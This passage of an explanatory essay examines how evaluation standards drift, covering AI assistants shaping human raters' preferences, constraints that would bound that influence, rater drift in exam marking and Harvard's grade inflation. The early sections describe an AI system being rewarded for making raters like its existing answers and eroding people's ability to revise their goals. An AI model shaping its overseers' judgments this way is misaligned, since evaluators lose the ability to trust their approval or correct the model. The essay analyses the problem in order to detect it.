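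The *Encyclopedia* cites a study in which the order and framing of cases affected professional philosophers' judgments, and neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect. Two equally careful raters could therefore end up with different criteria if they saw the same outputs in different orders. David Copp objected that if people can change their minds while the relevant facts stay the same, the standard of justification drifts. Defenders reply that a belief can become better justified even while it is changing. That reply is reasonable when the changes come from new arguments and evidence, but less convincing if something else is pushing them in one direction.

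### Why a rater's later approval proves little

An AI assistant's critiques can change a rater's criteria. After a year of reading them, the rater may have to judge answers from the same model, or from another with the same habits. If the rater approves, the answers may be good, or the rater may have learned to like such answers from the critiques.

Suppose a developer thinks it equally likely that the year improved the rater's standard or merely shifted it towards the assistant's habits. The rater would approve of the assistant's answers with probability 95% if the standard had improved and 90% if it had merely shifted, since a shifted standard favours those answers. Approval then raises the probability that the standard improved from 50% to only 51%. If the developer instead asked someone who has never used the assistant, and who would approve with probability 80% if the new standard is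 better and 30% if it isn't, that person's approval would raise the probability from 50% to 73%.

The philosopher Norman Daniels imposed a similar requirement on reflective equilibrium, which the *Encyclopedia* calls the *independence constraint*. If a background theory supports a moral principle, the theory must not rest on the same judgments that support the principle, or it adds no further support. Suppose the rater likes answers with headings because they think a clear answer shows its structure, and they learned that idea of clarity from the assistant's critiques. The principle, the critiques and the answers agree only because they share a source. Similarly, GPT-4 scored well against labels that people had chosen after seeing its suggestions.

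This loop can arise without anyone intending it. Training on human approval rewards a model both for giving better answers and for making people like the answers it already gives. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) makes the same point about welfare, arguing that satisfying a preference an AI has induced is not the same as serving a commitment that someone understands, endorses on reflection and can still revise. An AI that pursues a person's stated goal may even gradually reduce their ability to change it.

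This argument undermines approval as evidence but does not show that the new standard is worse. A music teacher shapes a pupil's taste, and the pupil may later admire the teacher's playing. Few people would call that corruption, partly because other musicians can judge the teacher for themselves.

### Limiting how far a system may change people

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, suggest that developers should accept that AI systems change people's preferences and should limit how the systems do so. Their framework is a mathematical sketch without experiments. It treats a person's preferences as changing during the interaction and accepts only systems that meet certain constraints.

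One constraint is *reflective endorsement*, which requires that a person looking back at the end of the period not strongly object to what happened. It has the weakness just described because it uses the person's preferences at that later time, so a rater whose standard had been thoroughly distorted would be satisfied with the result.

A second constraint, *bounded influence*, does not rely on approval. It compares the person with how they would probably have developed under some baseline, such as minimal intervention or, in education, a human tutor:

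gap(t) = distance between expected preferences at time t with the system and with the baseline

The gap must never exceed a fixed cap, and the sum of the gaps over time must stay within a budget. As Kanwal and Tran define it, the cap limits the total gap built up by time t, although they describe it as a limit on the speed of change. Limiting the total gap is more useful against drift. If a pass mark starts at 70 and falls two points per generation while the baseline stays at 70, the gap reaches six points in the third generation and breaks a five-point cap. The pass mark would never break a rule that allowed up to five points of movement per generation.

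The cap on distance from the baseline does not distinguish improvements from other changes. A rater who has learned to spot invented citations may have moved as far from the baseline as one who has learned to favor bullet points. Kanwal and Tran accept that deciding which changes count as improvements requires further value judgments, which their framework can only make explicit.

### Four tests on one rater

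Suppose a rater has worked with an AI assistant for a year. At the start, when a user asked whether to repair a fifteen-year-old boiler, the rater preferred a short paragraph that recommended replacing it. Now the rater prefers an answer that uses headings and bullet points and qualifies almost every claim.

Suppose a rater's taste for hedging is an improvement, because the plain answers really were overconfident and the rater learned to notice. Suppose also that the rater's taste for heavy structure is a corruption that came from seeing the assistant's layout every day. No developer would know this, but a good test should accept the taste for hedging and reject the one for heavy structure.

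A developer could explain the new standard to the earlier evaluators and ask whether they endorse it. Colleagues who never used the assistant would have to stand in for the rater as they were a year ago. They would probably accept the hedging after seeing ten confident answers that turned out to be wrong. But they might also accept the structure, because "it makes answers easier to scan" sounds like a good reason.

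Explaining a choice to people to learn their preferences can also change those preferences. Kanwal and Tran cite a classic finding that people favour a medical treatment more when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, although the odds are identical. The test can also reject real refinements, since some improvements are hard to appreciate until you see them. Showing the colleagues hundreds of the assistant's answers might help, but it would expose them to the same influence the developer is trying to check.

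Requiring the earlier and later evaluators to agree would be safer, but it would block a lot of learning. A rule by Carroll and colleagues accepts a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing under every preference the person might come to have. Kanwal and Tran make a similar objection to this rule, which they expect would often recommend doing nothing.

A developer could instead take the assistant away for a month and see whether the new preferences survive. In this example, the good preference could disappear while the bad one survives. The rater may stop penalising overconfidence because it is harder to spot without help, as Saunders's raters found fewer planted flaws when they worked without critiques. The liking for headings could persist out of habit, as the bias from AI images briefly did in Glickman and Sharot's experiment. Survival shows how well the rater has learned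 a preference, not whether the preference is good. The test is still useful for deciding whether marks from before and after the assistant's removal are comparable.

The best of the four tests is whether the new preference predicts outcomes people care about, because the answer does not depend on anyone's taste. For hedging, the developer could check whether qualified claims are true less often than unqualified ones. The qualifications are informative if 90% of the unqualified claims and 60% of the qualified ones are true, but not if 85% of both are. For structure, the developer could give people the same content with and without headings and compare how well they understand it. The two preferences need separate tests, because good hedging could otherwise make up for useless headings.

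But someone still has to choose which outcomes to measure. Hedged answers might lead to fewer bad boiler purchases because more people put off the decision, and whether that is an improvement depends on how much the developer cares about people living in cold houses while they wait. User satisfaction would be a poor choice, because a year of reading the assistant's answers may have changed the users' standards too. Some qualities, such as tact, may have no measurable outcome that everyone accepts. Kanwal and Tran limit their constraint on false beliefs to factual errors and exclude moral disagreements.

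The last test is whether the rater can state the new criterion and reverse it. The developer asks the rater to write the rule down, then to mark last year's answers again by the old standard. If the new marks match the old ones, the rater can still use both standards, and the change looks more like a choice. But the corrupt preference passes easily, because a rule in favour of headings is simple to write and drop. The refined one may fail, because someone who has learned to notice overconfidence may be unable to ignore it and may struggle to say how much is too much. One EvalGen user preferred "Nike" to "Nike Shoes" without ever putting that criterion into words. Even if the rater can go back, a reward model trained on the past year's marks will keep the new standard until someone retrains it.

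Combining the tests means deciding which mistakes to tolerate. Suppose each test passes 80% of refinements and 40% of corruptions, and the tests' errors are independent.

| Rule | Refinements accepted | Corruptions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The change must pass all four tests | 41% | 3% |
| The change must pass at least one | Nearly 100% | 87% |

The errors would often occur together, because a persuasive rater could win over former colleagues and also write a convincing rule. For three of the tests, the developer also needs evidence from before the change: the earlier evaluators' verdicts, the rater's marks from before the assistant arrived, and the old answers to mark again. Someone has to save all of these before anyone knows that the standard will change.

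## Exam marking: remarking old answers to catch a moving standard

People usually have to mark written test answers, and next year's raters may be stricter or more lenient than this year's. Testing researchers call a change in how raters apply their criteria *rater drift*. A testing programme that missed it could report that children were writing better when the raters had only become more lenient. To check for this, large programmes routinely save old answers and the marks raters gave them.

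The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which measures what American schoolchildren know in reading, mathematics and other subjects, documents its marking in detail. According to NCES, the government statistics agency responsible for it, 128 people marked about 2.06 million written answers to 282 questions in the 2022 mathematics tests. Each rater marked an average of around 16,000 answers, which leaves plenty of time for a rater's standard to change.

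### Training raters to one standard

Every NAEP question has a scoring guide, with real pupils' answers as examples of each mark. Raters train on one question at a time. Before marking long answers, or short ones with complicated scoring guides, each rater must mark a set of answers whose correct marks the trainers already know. Raters then see one answer at a time on a screen and cannot see the same pupil's other answers.

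Supervisors check about 5% of each rater's work. A second rater also marks a random sample of answers, about 5% in the largest assessments and 25% in small ones. NAEP's *Scoring Monitoring* makes trainers responsible for keeping their teams from drifting, with wall charts and *calibration* sets of answers that already have agreed marks. Raters mark these answers to show whether they still apply the rubric correctly.

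Wendler, Glazer and Cline (2019), in *Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE General Test*, had 46 experienced raters each mark as many as 630 essays for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools. The effect of calibrating on the first day lasted through at least three days of marking, and they concluded that daily calibration may not be necessary. However, the mix of good and bad essays may have differed from what raters see in normal work, and a three-day study provides little evidence about how marking changes from one year to the next.

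Second marking can't show whether the standard has moved since last year. Two raters who work in the same week, after the same training, may agree on nearly every answer even if both are more lenient than last year's raters. To compare the two years, this year's raters have to mark some of the answers that last year's raters marked.

### Marking old answers again

In rescoring, which testing programmes call trend scoring, today's raters do exactly that. It works as follows:

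1. The programme keeps answers from an earlier test, along with their original marks.
2. When it uses the same question again, it selects a sample of the old answers.
3. Today's raters mark the sample under the old rubric.
4. Statisticians compare the two marks for each answer.

The answers haven't changed, so a consistent difference between the two sets of marks must come from the marking.

Suppose a question is worth up to 4 marks, and pupils averaged 2.40 when it was first used. Today's raters give those same answers an average of 2.52, and they give a new group of pupils an average of 2.60. If the raters are as lenient on the new answers as on the old ones, 0.12 of the 0.20 rise comes from more lenient marking, and the real gain is 2.60 − 2.52 = 0.08.

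Some of the 0.12 could be chance, because two raters rarely agree on everything. The usual check is a *paired t-test*, which compares the average change with the amount by which it would vary from sample to sample:

t = D / (s / √N)

D is the average of today's mark minus the old mark, s is the standard deviation of those differences, and N is the number of answers. If today's raters marked 500 old answers, raised 85 of them by one mark, lowered 25 by one mark and left 390 alone, then D is (85 − 25) / 500 = 0.12. The standard deviation is about 0.45, so the denominator, s/√N, is about 0.02 and t is about 5.9. Chance alone would almost never produce a t that large.

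From the same figures, the shift is between about 0.08 and 0.16 with 95% confidence, so the real gain in the pupils' work is between 0.04 and 0.12. This range doesn't allow for any luck in which pupils took the test.

The correction depends on the average shift being the same for old and new answers. Suppose today's raters are more generous only towards answers that used to get 2 marks, and score these 0.3 higher on average. If 40% of the old answers got 2 marks, the average shift is 0.12, as before. But if only 25% of the new answers are of that quality, leniency has added 0.075 to the new average, and the real gain is 0.125 instead of 0.08.

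Programmes prefer correcting the raters to adjusting the results. In the procedure described in NCES's *t statistics*, raters had to stop marking if t fell outside −1.5 to 1.5. The trainer and supervisor then decided what to do, which usually meant discussing answers with the raters or retraining them. NCES estimated that with large samples about 15% of acceptable results would fall outside this range. That is a lot of false alarms, but they take up only some marking time, while unnoticed drift can spoil a comparison between years.

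NCES also sets a tolerance for how often today's marks exactly match the old ones. For questions with four to six score levels, the match rate should be within 10 percent of the rate at which raters agreed with each other in the earlier year. In the example, 78% of the marks match, so if the original raters agreed 80% of the time, the question would pass despite clear evidence of drift. Exact agreement ignores the direction of changes, so the rate would still be 78% if raters had raised 55 answers and lowered 55.

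Checking raters against only the most recent test has the same weakness as testing each new judge model against the previous one. Suppose the raters' standard moves by 0.01 marks at every test and the denominator of t is again 0.02. The average value of t is then 0.5, and the check stops the raters only slightly more often than if the standard had not moved. After ten tests the standard has moved by 0.10 marks. Rescoring answers from the first test, if they had been kept, would give a t of about 5.

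### When the average hides the change

Raters can change their standard without changing their average mark. The table shows an invented set of 400 old answers to a question worth up to 2 marks.

| Mark | Answers given this mark by the original raters | By today's raters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 130 |
| 1 | 200 | 140 |
| 2 | 100 | 130 |

Both averages are exactly 1, so t is 0, but today's raters give the top and bottom marks much more often. A pupil's mark for a middling answer now depends more on which side of the line a rater puts it.

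A *test of marginal homogeneity*, which the statistician Alan Stuart published in 1955, can detect this. It compares the share of answers at every mark instead of the average:

Q = d′ V⁻¹ d

Here d lists the differences between the two sets of shares, and V describes how much those differences would vary by chance if the standard had stayed the same. In effect, Q is the sum of the squared differences, each divided by its expected variation, with an adjustment because a rise in one share means a fall in another.

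Suppose 40 of the answers in the table went from 1 mark to 0, 40 from 1 to 2, 10 from 0 to 1, and 10 from 2 to 1. Q is then 36. With three possible marks, Q would exceed 6 by chance only about one time in twenty. In earlier work, Sgammato and Donoghue found that Q detected drift better than the paired t-test under some conditions, and they recommended using Q.

### How the choice of old answers misleads

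Both tests assume that the old answers are a fair sample of what the original raters marked, but testing programmes often choose them differently. If only 3% of pupils got full marks, a fair sample of 100 answers would include about three full-mark answers, too few to show whether today's raters have started to misjudge excellent answers. A programme might instead take an equal number of answers at every mark, or choose half the sample that way and half in proportion to how many answers got each mark. NAEP uses such a mixture.

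Donoghue, McClellan and Hess (2022), in *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time*, showed that this choice can make the usual statistics badly misleading. McClellan, Donoghue and Gladkova (2023), in *Properties of Three Statistics Used to Monitor the Quality of Constructed-Response Scoring*, extended the result to *Cohen's kappa*, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

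kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In their example, raters mark answers simply right or wrong, and 80% of the answers are marked right. A second rater marking the same answers gives a "right" to 90% of those first marked right and 40% of those first marked wrong. Today's raters behave the same way, so there is no drift. The table shows what rescoring would find with different samples. McClellan and colleagues worked out the first three rows, and the last row applies the same rates to an equal split of "right" and "wrong" answers.

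| Share of the sample originally marked right | Share marked right today | Exact agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (a fair sample) | 80% | 84% | 0.50 |
| 90% | 85% | 87% | 0.41 |
| 70% | 75% | 81% | 0.53 |
| 50% (an equal split) | 65% | 75% | 0.50 |

With the equal split, today's raters look far more lenient than the original ones, even though no drift has happened. On a sample of 400 answers, t would be about 6.3, which would normally be very strong evidence of drift.

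Some of the original marks were mistakes or lucky calls. Another rater on the same day would have marked right 40% of the answers that were first marked wrong. In a fair sample, unluckily low marks are as common as luckily high ones, so the two cancel out. A sample with extra "wrong" answers contains extra unlucky ones, and their marks rise when someone marks them again. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and it often happens when people remeasure an extreme group.

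The choice of sample can also hide real drift. Suppose today's raters have become stricter, and mark only 80% of the old "right" answers right, and 30% of the old "wrong" ones. On a fair sample, the share marked right would fall from 80% to 70%. But if the programme chose a sample in which 60% of the answers had been marked right, today's raters would also mark 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 30% = 60% of them right. A larger sample with the same mix would not reveal the change.

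One remedy is to reweight the results. In the equal-split sample, giving the old "right" answers 80% of the weight and the "wrong" ones 20% produces the correct figure of 80% (0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40%). Donoghue and colleagues found that reweighted statistics have the right value on average but may not follow the usual significance tables. A statistician could therefore estimate the shift correctly and still be wrong about whether chance explains it.

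### Comparing like with like

A better method uses the second marks that a programme already collected in the first year. Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, tested it in a large simulation. For each possible mark, a statistician takes the old answers that got this mark from their first rater, and compares two groups of scores:

- the marks that a second rater gave to such answers in the original year
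- the marks that today's raters give to such answers

If the standard hasn't moved, the two groups should look the same, whatever the mix of answers in the sample. An answer with an unluckily low first mark should rise in both groups, so the effect of luck cancels out.

The method produces one result for each mark, and a programme usually wants a single verdict. The version that worked best in the simulation was

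E = Σ w × (difference at each mark) / √(Σ w² × (variance of that difference))

The weight w is the share of all the original answers that got that mark. In the example where the sample hid the drift, today's raters mark 10 percentage points fewer answers right in both groups (80% against 90%, and 30% against 40%). If the programme rescored 400 answers and had second marks from the original year for another 400 in the same mix, E would be about −3.6, far beyond what chance is likely to produce, although the ordinary comparison showed no change.

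Donoghue and Sgammato simulated 78,750 combinations of sample size, question difficulty, type of sample and amount of drift, with 1,000 runs of each. Without drift, the ordinary t-test gave far too many false alarms with equal splits, too many with mixed samples, and an acceptable number only with proportional samples. The new statistics gave false alarms in about 2% of runs or fewer, on average, with every type of sample. When there was drift, E detected it in 79% of runs on average, and in nearly all runs when the drift was large.

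They also tried versions that use only the order of the marks, since the gap between 1 and 2 may not mean the same as the gap between 3 and 4. These did slightly worse, but the simulated marks were evenly spaced, which may have favoured the versions based on averages. Real raters could also drift in ways that the simulation didn't include.

The same problem can arise whenever someone picks a sample by its old scores and has another evaluator rescore it. Donoghue and Sgammato mention automated scoring engines, including cases where a new version of an engine replaces an old one. Developers could make the same mistake when they compare two judge models on a test set with extra failures.

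### Putting two tests on one scale

Rescoring shows whether the raters have changed, but the questions change too. A programme can't set the same paper every year, because a reused paper is no longer the same test once pupils and teachers know the questions (Center for Assessment, 2021). States therefore write mostly new questions and use *equating*, which puts scores from two versions of a test on one scale.

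A common way to compare tests from different years is to include some of the old questions in the new test. Suppose last year's pupils averaged 60 out of 100 on the whole test and 6.0 out of 10 on ten questions that are reused this year. This year's pupils also average 60 on their test, but 6.5 on the reused questions. If those questions represent the whole test fairly, this year's pupils would have averaged 65 on last year's test. The new test must therefore be 5 points harder, so the programme adds 5 points to this year's scores.

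Most large programmes do this with *item response theory*, which gives every pupil an ability and every question a difficulty on one scale. In the simplest version,

P(pupil answers correctly) = 1 / (1 + exp(difficulty − ability))

This is the same curve that turns reward-model scores into preferences, and here too, adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty leaves its predictions unchanged. Marks from a new test with new pupils therefore can't show by themselves whether the pupils got better or the questions got easier. Questions common to both tests can show which happened, as long as their difficulty hasn't changed. It might have if, for example, teachers now spend more time on that topic or the questions have leaked.

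When answers are written, changes in the raters can also distort the scores. Suppose that this year's raters are more lenient, and that this accounts for 0.3 of the 0.5-point rise on the common questions. They are equally lenient on the rest of the paper, so leniency accounts for 3 points of the average of 60. Under last year's marking, the pupils would have scored 57 on the new paper, which is equivalent to 62 on the old one. The programme still correctly calculates that the new paper is 5 points harder, so it reports a score of 65. The public sees a 5-point gain, but the pupils improved by only 2 points.

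Statistical models can estimate raters' severity too. A *many-facet Rasch model* predicts a mark from the pupil's ability minus the question's difficulty and the rater's severity. *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift* estimates a separate severity for each rater in each period of marking. This works well for finding a rater who has become stricter than their colleagues. But if every rater becomes more lenient and every pupil weaker by the same amount, the marks look the same as before.

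Comparing scores from two years requires a link that stays fixed between them. A programme can use raters who mark both tests, but raters change, so *Accuracy of performance-test linking based on a many-facet Rasch model* tests what happens to the link when some of the shared raters and tasks drift. Old answers are a safer link because they can't change. Donoghue and Sgammato write that when rescoring shows the marking of a common question has shifted too far, a programme may have to drop the question or treat it as a different question in each year. Either way, the question no longer helps keep the scale fixed.

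### How far raters drift

With all these controls, drift can be very small. Researchers at Measurement Incorporated, a test-scoring company, measured raters against answers that experts had already marked, using three annual rounds (2016 to 2018) of a testing programme shared by several US states. According to the company's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* (2019), the total drift changed pupils' final scores by less than one point, on tests whose scores spanned 432 to 582 points.

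Some parts of the test drifted more than the total score. Mathematics marking was fairly stable, while raters became slightly stricter on short answers in English. On essays, they became slightly stricter on some qualities and moderately more lenient on others. The total drifted less because changes in opposite directions partly cancel and raters marked only some of the questions by hand. A school that used the essay marks alone to decide what to teach could be misled more than the small drift in the total suggests. The company also trained and monitored the raters, so the study can't show how far they would drift if nobody checked them.

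Classroom observers did less well. Casabianca, Lockwood and McCaffrey (2014), in *Trends in Classroom Observation Scores*, studied two years of ratings of 458 middle-school teachers, made using a standard protocol for judging teaching quality. The raters' severity kept changing for nearly two years, and their standards grew further apart instead of converging.

Raters growing apart is a different problem from raters becoming more lenient together. Suppose two observers give the same lesson 4.1 and 3.9 on a seven-point scale in the first year, and 4.5 and 3.5 in the second. The average is 4 both times, so a check on the average would miss that a teacher's score now depends much more on who visits. A programme can detect this by calculating a separate shift for each rater, but that takes many more rescored items than calculating one shift for the whole group.

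The two studies differ in subject, raters and methods, so the gap between their results can't be attributed to any one cause. Teaching is probably harder to judge than a short mathematics answer, and the teaching rubric leaves more to the observer's judgment.

### Why exams can do this, and when they can't

Rescoring needs an unchanged task, stored answers, and raters who can learn the old rubric. NAEP has all three because it planned for them. It keeps the rubrics and training materials, and staff record every decision about how to mark a question so that the next team can train the same way. NCES's *Score Range and Percentage of Exact Agreement for the Constructed-Response Items* reports on reading answers that nine-year-olds wrote in 2012 and raters marked again in 2020. Developers can do something similar by running a judge model on stored outputs with frozen human labels. Few other kinds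 of evaluation are so well prepared, and university grades have no common scale.

Even with good records, rescoring old answers preserves the old standard but doesn't show that it was right. If the first raters were too harsh on unusual but correct answers, every later team has to be equally harsh to pass the check. A programme that discovers such a mistake has to choose between marking correctly and keeping its results comparable with earlier ones.

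The comparison also fails when the test itself changes. NCES lists several cases with no figures for agreement between years. In 2008, the scoring procedures for the arts assessment differed from those of earlier years. In 2009, the science assessment started a new trend line. In 2011, pupils took the writing test on a computer for the first time, so the scores could not be compared with earlier ones. NCES did not publish results for the 2017 writing test because early analyses found factors that might have distorted the measurement.

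A programme that changes only its rubric can sometimes keep new scores comparable with old ones by having today's raters mark old answers under both rubrics. Suppose the old answers averaged 2.40 with the original raters, and today's raters give them 2.52 under the old rubric and 2.30 under the new one. The raters have become more lenient by 0.12, and the new rubric is stricter by 0.22. Without the marks under the old rubric, the programme would see only a fall of 0.10 and might conclude that its raters had become slightly harsher.

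Remarking old answers works less well when the new rubric gives marks for something the old question did not ask for. If pupils now get a mark for quoting evidence from the text, those who answered years earlier will lose that mark because nobody told them to quote, and today's pupils will seem to have improved a great deal. Remarking can still show whether raters apply the old criteria as they used to, but it cannot show how the earlier pupils would have done on the new task.

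## University grades: a standard that rose for decades

Universities, like testing programmes, mark new work every year, but they rarely have current staff re-mark old papers, and most courses lack the repeated questions needed for equating. A rise in grades therefore doesn't show whether students got better or marking got easier. A rise caused by easier marking is called *grade inflation*. Harvard's grades have risen for over a century, and the university has published recent figures and its own account of the causes.

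A's made up 24% of all grades at Harvard College in 2005, 40.3% in 2015 and 60.2% in 2025, according to a report by its dean of undergraduate education, Claybaugh (2025), *Re-Centering Academics at Harvard College*. CBS News, in *Harvard faculty votes to limit number of A's awarded*, put the 2005 share at 20%, while other outlets said a quarter. A faculty subcommittee's *A proposal for updating grading policies* (2026) puts the recent share at two-thirds, probably because it counts only letter grades and not pass/fail courses.

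Rinard (2026), in *I Voted for the Cap on A's*, listed the share of A's in Harvard's philosophy courses for each year from 2015–16 to 2025–26: 30, 32, 33, 44, 41, 54, 58, 55, 59, 62 and 66%. The share rose 36 points overall, 24 of them in 2018–19 and 2020–21. Much of the teaching in 2020–21 was remote, but the earlier jump came before the pandemic. The share fell in two other years, so a department that looked at only one year's change could easily have concluded that grades weren't rising.

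### Why no instructor could go back alone

Claybaugh's office surveyed faculty in the summer of 2025, choosing people such as directors of undergraduate studies and teachers of large introductory courses. About half said they could not give students the grades they had earned, and the rest said they could do so only with difficulty. Her report names several pressures:

- Instructors judge their own grading against their colleagues' and don't want to be outliers.
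- They compete for students, because high enrolments can bring a department more posts and guaranteed teaching for its graduate students.
- Since a faculty vote in 2008, every course has had compulsory student evaluations, and instructors without tenure fear that low scores will cost them a job.
- Students challenge their grades, and some advisers argue on their behalf.
- For about a decade, the College urged faculty to remember that many students were stressed or poorly prepared, and many instructors responded by grading more leniently.
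- Instructors replaced big exams with frequent small assignments, group projects and creative work, which they found harder to grade in a differentiated way. Some gave an A to anyone who completed all the work.

Instructors' fear that strict grading or heavy workloads will bring bad evaluations is largely mistaken. Harvard's analysis found that grades barely predicted evaluation scores and workload did not predict them at all. But believing in the link was enough to affect how instructors graded.

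The subcommittee calls grade inflation a *collective-action problem*, in which everyone would gain from a change that would hurt anyone who made it alone. From 2005 to 2025, the share of A's rose by about 1.8 percentage points a year. Suppose each instructor, to be safe, gives a share of A's 1.8 points above the previous year's average. This alone would reproduce the whole rise, although no instructor would ever move far from the norm.

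Suppose 100 instructors have classes of equal size, and one goes back to giving A's to 24% of students, as in 2005, while the others give them to 60%. The average falls by 0.36 percentage points, a fifth of one year's rise. That instructor's students have less than half the chance of an A that they would have in the other classes, and many of them can choose another course. If all 100 instructors went back together, students could not improve their chances by switching.

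Copying colleagues doesn't raise grades by itself. If every instructor matched last year's average exactly, the share of A's would stay the same. The other pressures cause the 1.8-point increase, and copying makes each year's increase the next year's starting point. Harvard's student handbook reserves an A for work of "extraordinary distinction", but it doesn't specify how rare such work should be, so the definition did little to hold grades down.

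### Did the students get better?

Grades should rise if students do better work. When Claybaugh's report came out, The Harvard Independent quoted students who called out, "You admitted us because we had straight A's." In Harvard's evaluations, students reported 6.30 hours of work outside class per course in spring 2025, up from 5.55 in spring 2015. A 14% increase in hours could plausibly produce better work.

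Harvard's *Key Points for Deliberation* (2026), a summary of the subcommittee's case, states that the recent rise "does not reflect improved student performance", but gives no measurement of students' work. Nearly all the faculty surveyed thought grades did not match the quality of the work, and instructors new to Harvard were surprised by its leniency. In a 2026 survey of graduating seniors, reported in The Indian Express' *Harvard University has an A-grade problem*, 48% said they had received a higher grade than they deserved in some course, and 41% said they had not. These are opinions, and people may remember past students' work as better than it was.

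Better evidence comes from *Why Have College Completion Rates Increased?* (2022), in which Denning, Eide and colleagues found that rising grades accounted for most of the increase in American completion rates. They then used three kinds of data to investigate why grades had risen.

In national surveys of students due to finish high school in 1992 and 2004, the later group earned higher college grades, even after adjusting for earlier mathematics scores, high school courses, background and type of college. The records of nine large public universities showed a similar rise among students with the same admission test scores, majors and first-semester courses. Neither comparison rules out that students learned more once they reached college.

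Two required science courses at a public liberal arts college gave the same final exams for several years. Students who took the courses later received higher course grades than earlier students who did equally well on the exams. According to Inside Higher Ed, entering the college one year later was associated with a grade 0.053 points higher on the four-point scale in these courses.

The repeated exam serves much the same purpose as the old answers that testing programmes keep. Later students may have heard what was on it, but that would have raised their exam scores without improving their other work, so a given score should then have gone with a lower course grade, not a higher one. A stronger objection is that students may have improved at things the final didn't test, such as laboratory reports. The evidence also covers only two courses at one college, and the data end well before Harvard's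 steepest rise. The study supports the view that standards fell in American colleges generally, but it can't show how much of Harvard's increase came from easier grading.

England's higher education regulator, the Office for Students, took a less direct approach. Its *Analysis of degree classifications over time* (2026) covers 142 universities and colleges, where the share of graduates with first-class degrees, the top category, rose from 15.8% in 2010–11 to 28.8% in 2023–24. Based on graduates' entry qualifications, subjects, ages and universities, a statistical model estimated that 17.7% would have earned firsts in 2023–24 if the 2010–11 pattern had held. That leaves about 11 points of the 13-point rise unexplained.

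The regulator acknowledges that better teaching could be responsible for the "unexplained" rise in grades. In the BBC's *First-class degrees more than double in a decade*, Steve West, then president of the association Universities UK, warned against assuming that students with lower entry grades cannot earn firsts. The English model compares students' qualifications on arrival with their final degrees, but it doesn't directly measure their work in between. An exam that stays the same gives much more information about whether students improved or marking became looser.

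Grades can also fall. In England, the share of firsts peaked at 37.7% in 2020–21, during the pandemic, and then declined three years in a row.

### The vote to cap A grades

In May 2026, Harvard's faculty voted 458 to 201 to limit A's in each course to 20% of the undergraduates enrolled, plus four. The cap takes effect in autumn 2027, and faculty will review it after three years. It doesn't limit A-minuses or lower grades. In a small course of ten undergraduates, for example, the extra four raise the limit from two A's to six.

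| Undergraduates in the course | Most A's allowed | Share of the course |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 100% |
| 10 | 6 | 60% |
| 20 | 8 | 40% |
| 100 | 24 | 24% |
| 150 | 34 | 23% |

Across the College, the subcommittee expects about 35% of grades to be A's, roughly the share in the early 2010s.

The faculty also voted 498 to 157 to use students' *average percentile rank* instead of their grade average when awarding honours and prizes. If a course has n students and a student ranks r-th from the bottom, then

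percentile rank = (r − 1) / (n − 1)

Students with the same grade share the average of their ranks, unless the instructor submits more detailed scores. An A-minus gives a percentile rank of about 38% in a lecture of 100 with 24 A's and 76 A-minuses, but about 17% in a seminar of ten with six A's and four A-minuses. The subcommittee hopes that the risk of a lower rank will offset the attraction of small courses, where A's are easier to get. These ranks will not appear on transcripts.

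A third proposal failed by 364 votes to 292. It would have added a "satisfactory-plus" for exceptional work, GBH (2026) reported. Harvard's *Faculty decisively approve grading changes* explains that courses can still opt out of the cap by grading work only as satisfactory or unsatisfactory, although some outlets described the rejected proposal as a way to opt out. The subcommittee had also decided against letting courses opt out and keep ordinary letter grades, because students would then have pressed instructors to offer uncapped courses until these became the norm.

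In 2004, Princeton set a 35% limit on A-range grades, which include A-minuses, and abandoned it a decade later, according to Global News's *Harvard faculty approves cap on A grades for undergraduate students*. Critics had said the limit put students at a disadvantage in competing for jobs and places in graduate school. By 2024–25, A-range grades made up 66.7% of Princeton's grades, according to Reason's *60% of Harvard Grades Were A's in 2025*.

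Princeton faced the same problem among universities that the instructor who returns to 24% alone faces among colleagues, and Harvard will face it too. Harvard's subcommittee consulted admissions deans at law and medical schools, who said they already adjust for differences between universities and that a cap would make Harvard's grades more useful. The deans may be right, but students choose among many employers and graduate programmes, and not all of these will adjust.

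The subcommittee also saw a flaw in Princeton's practice of monitoring departmental averages over several years, which left no individual instructor clearly responsible for meeting the target. In 2004, Wellesley College limited the average grade in each course, which let instructors give more A's if they lowered other students' grades. Harvard's cap applies to each course and only to A's.

Persuasion may have lowered grades somewhat before the cap began. Fox News, citing the student newspaper, reported that the share of A's fell from 60.2% in 2024–25 to 53.4% in autumn 2025, the term in which Claybaugh published her report. Students' work is unlikely to have become that much worse in a few months, so instructors probably graded more strictly, though some may also have set harder work, since Claybaugh had recommended more seated exams. The subcommittee argues that the effect of appeals for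 stricter grading doesn't last, because instructors who respond to them lose students to those who don't.

### What the cap holds in place

The subcommittee treats mastery as an absolute standard and distinction as a relative one. Every student in a course could in principle master the material and earn an A-minus, but only some can stand out. The subcommittee writes that better student work would "merely raise the bar" for an A.

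The cap therefore limits the number of A's without fixing the standard for one. Suppose a course with 100 students gives the maximum of 24 A's each year. The 24th-best student scores 86 on the final exam one year and 91 on an equally hard exam the next. A score of 88 would earn an A in the first year and an A-minus in the second.

| What changes | A's under a fixed standard | A's in a course at its cap |
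|---|---|---|
| Students do better work | More | Same number |
| Instructors mark more leniently | More | Same number |
| The course attracts stronger students | More | Same number |

Any of these causes could raise the number of A's under a fixed standard, but none of them changes it under the cap, so the figures would not show even a real improvement in students' work. The rater who always flagged the worst 10% of outputs hid a model's progress in the same way.

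The cap also doesn't limit grades below an A, so those can still drift. In a class of 100, an instructor could comply by giving 24 A's and 76 A-minuses, although an A-minus is supposed to certify full mastery. For instructors who want a wider spread, the subcommittee suggests but does not require a distribution of 20% A's, 30% A-minuses, 30% B-pluses and 20% grades below B-plus.

Rinard, who voted for the cap, plans to combine the two kinds of grading in her course on happiness. Written exams, marked against fixed expectations, will decide whether a student's grade falls in the A range. Difficult multiple-choice exams will then decide who in that range gets an A. A student can help a friend prepare for the written exams without lowering their own expected mark. This protects the mastery standard from competition, but the standard will stay the same only if she marks the written exams equally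 strictly every year.

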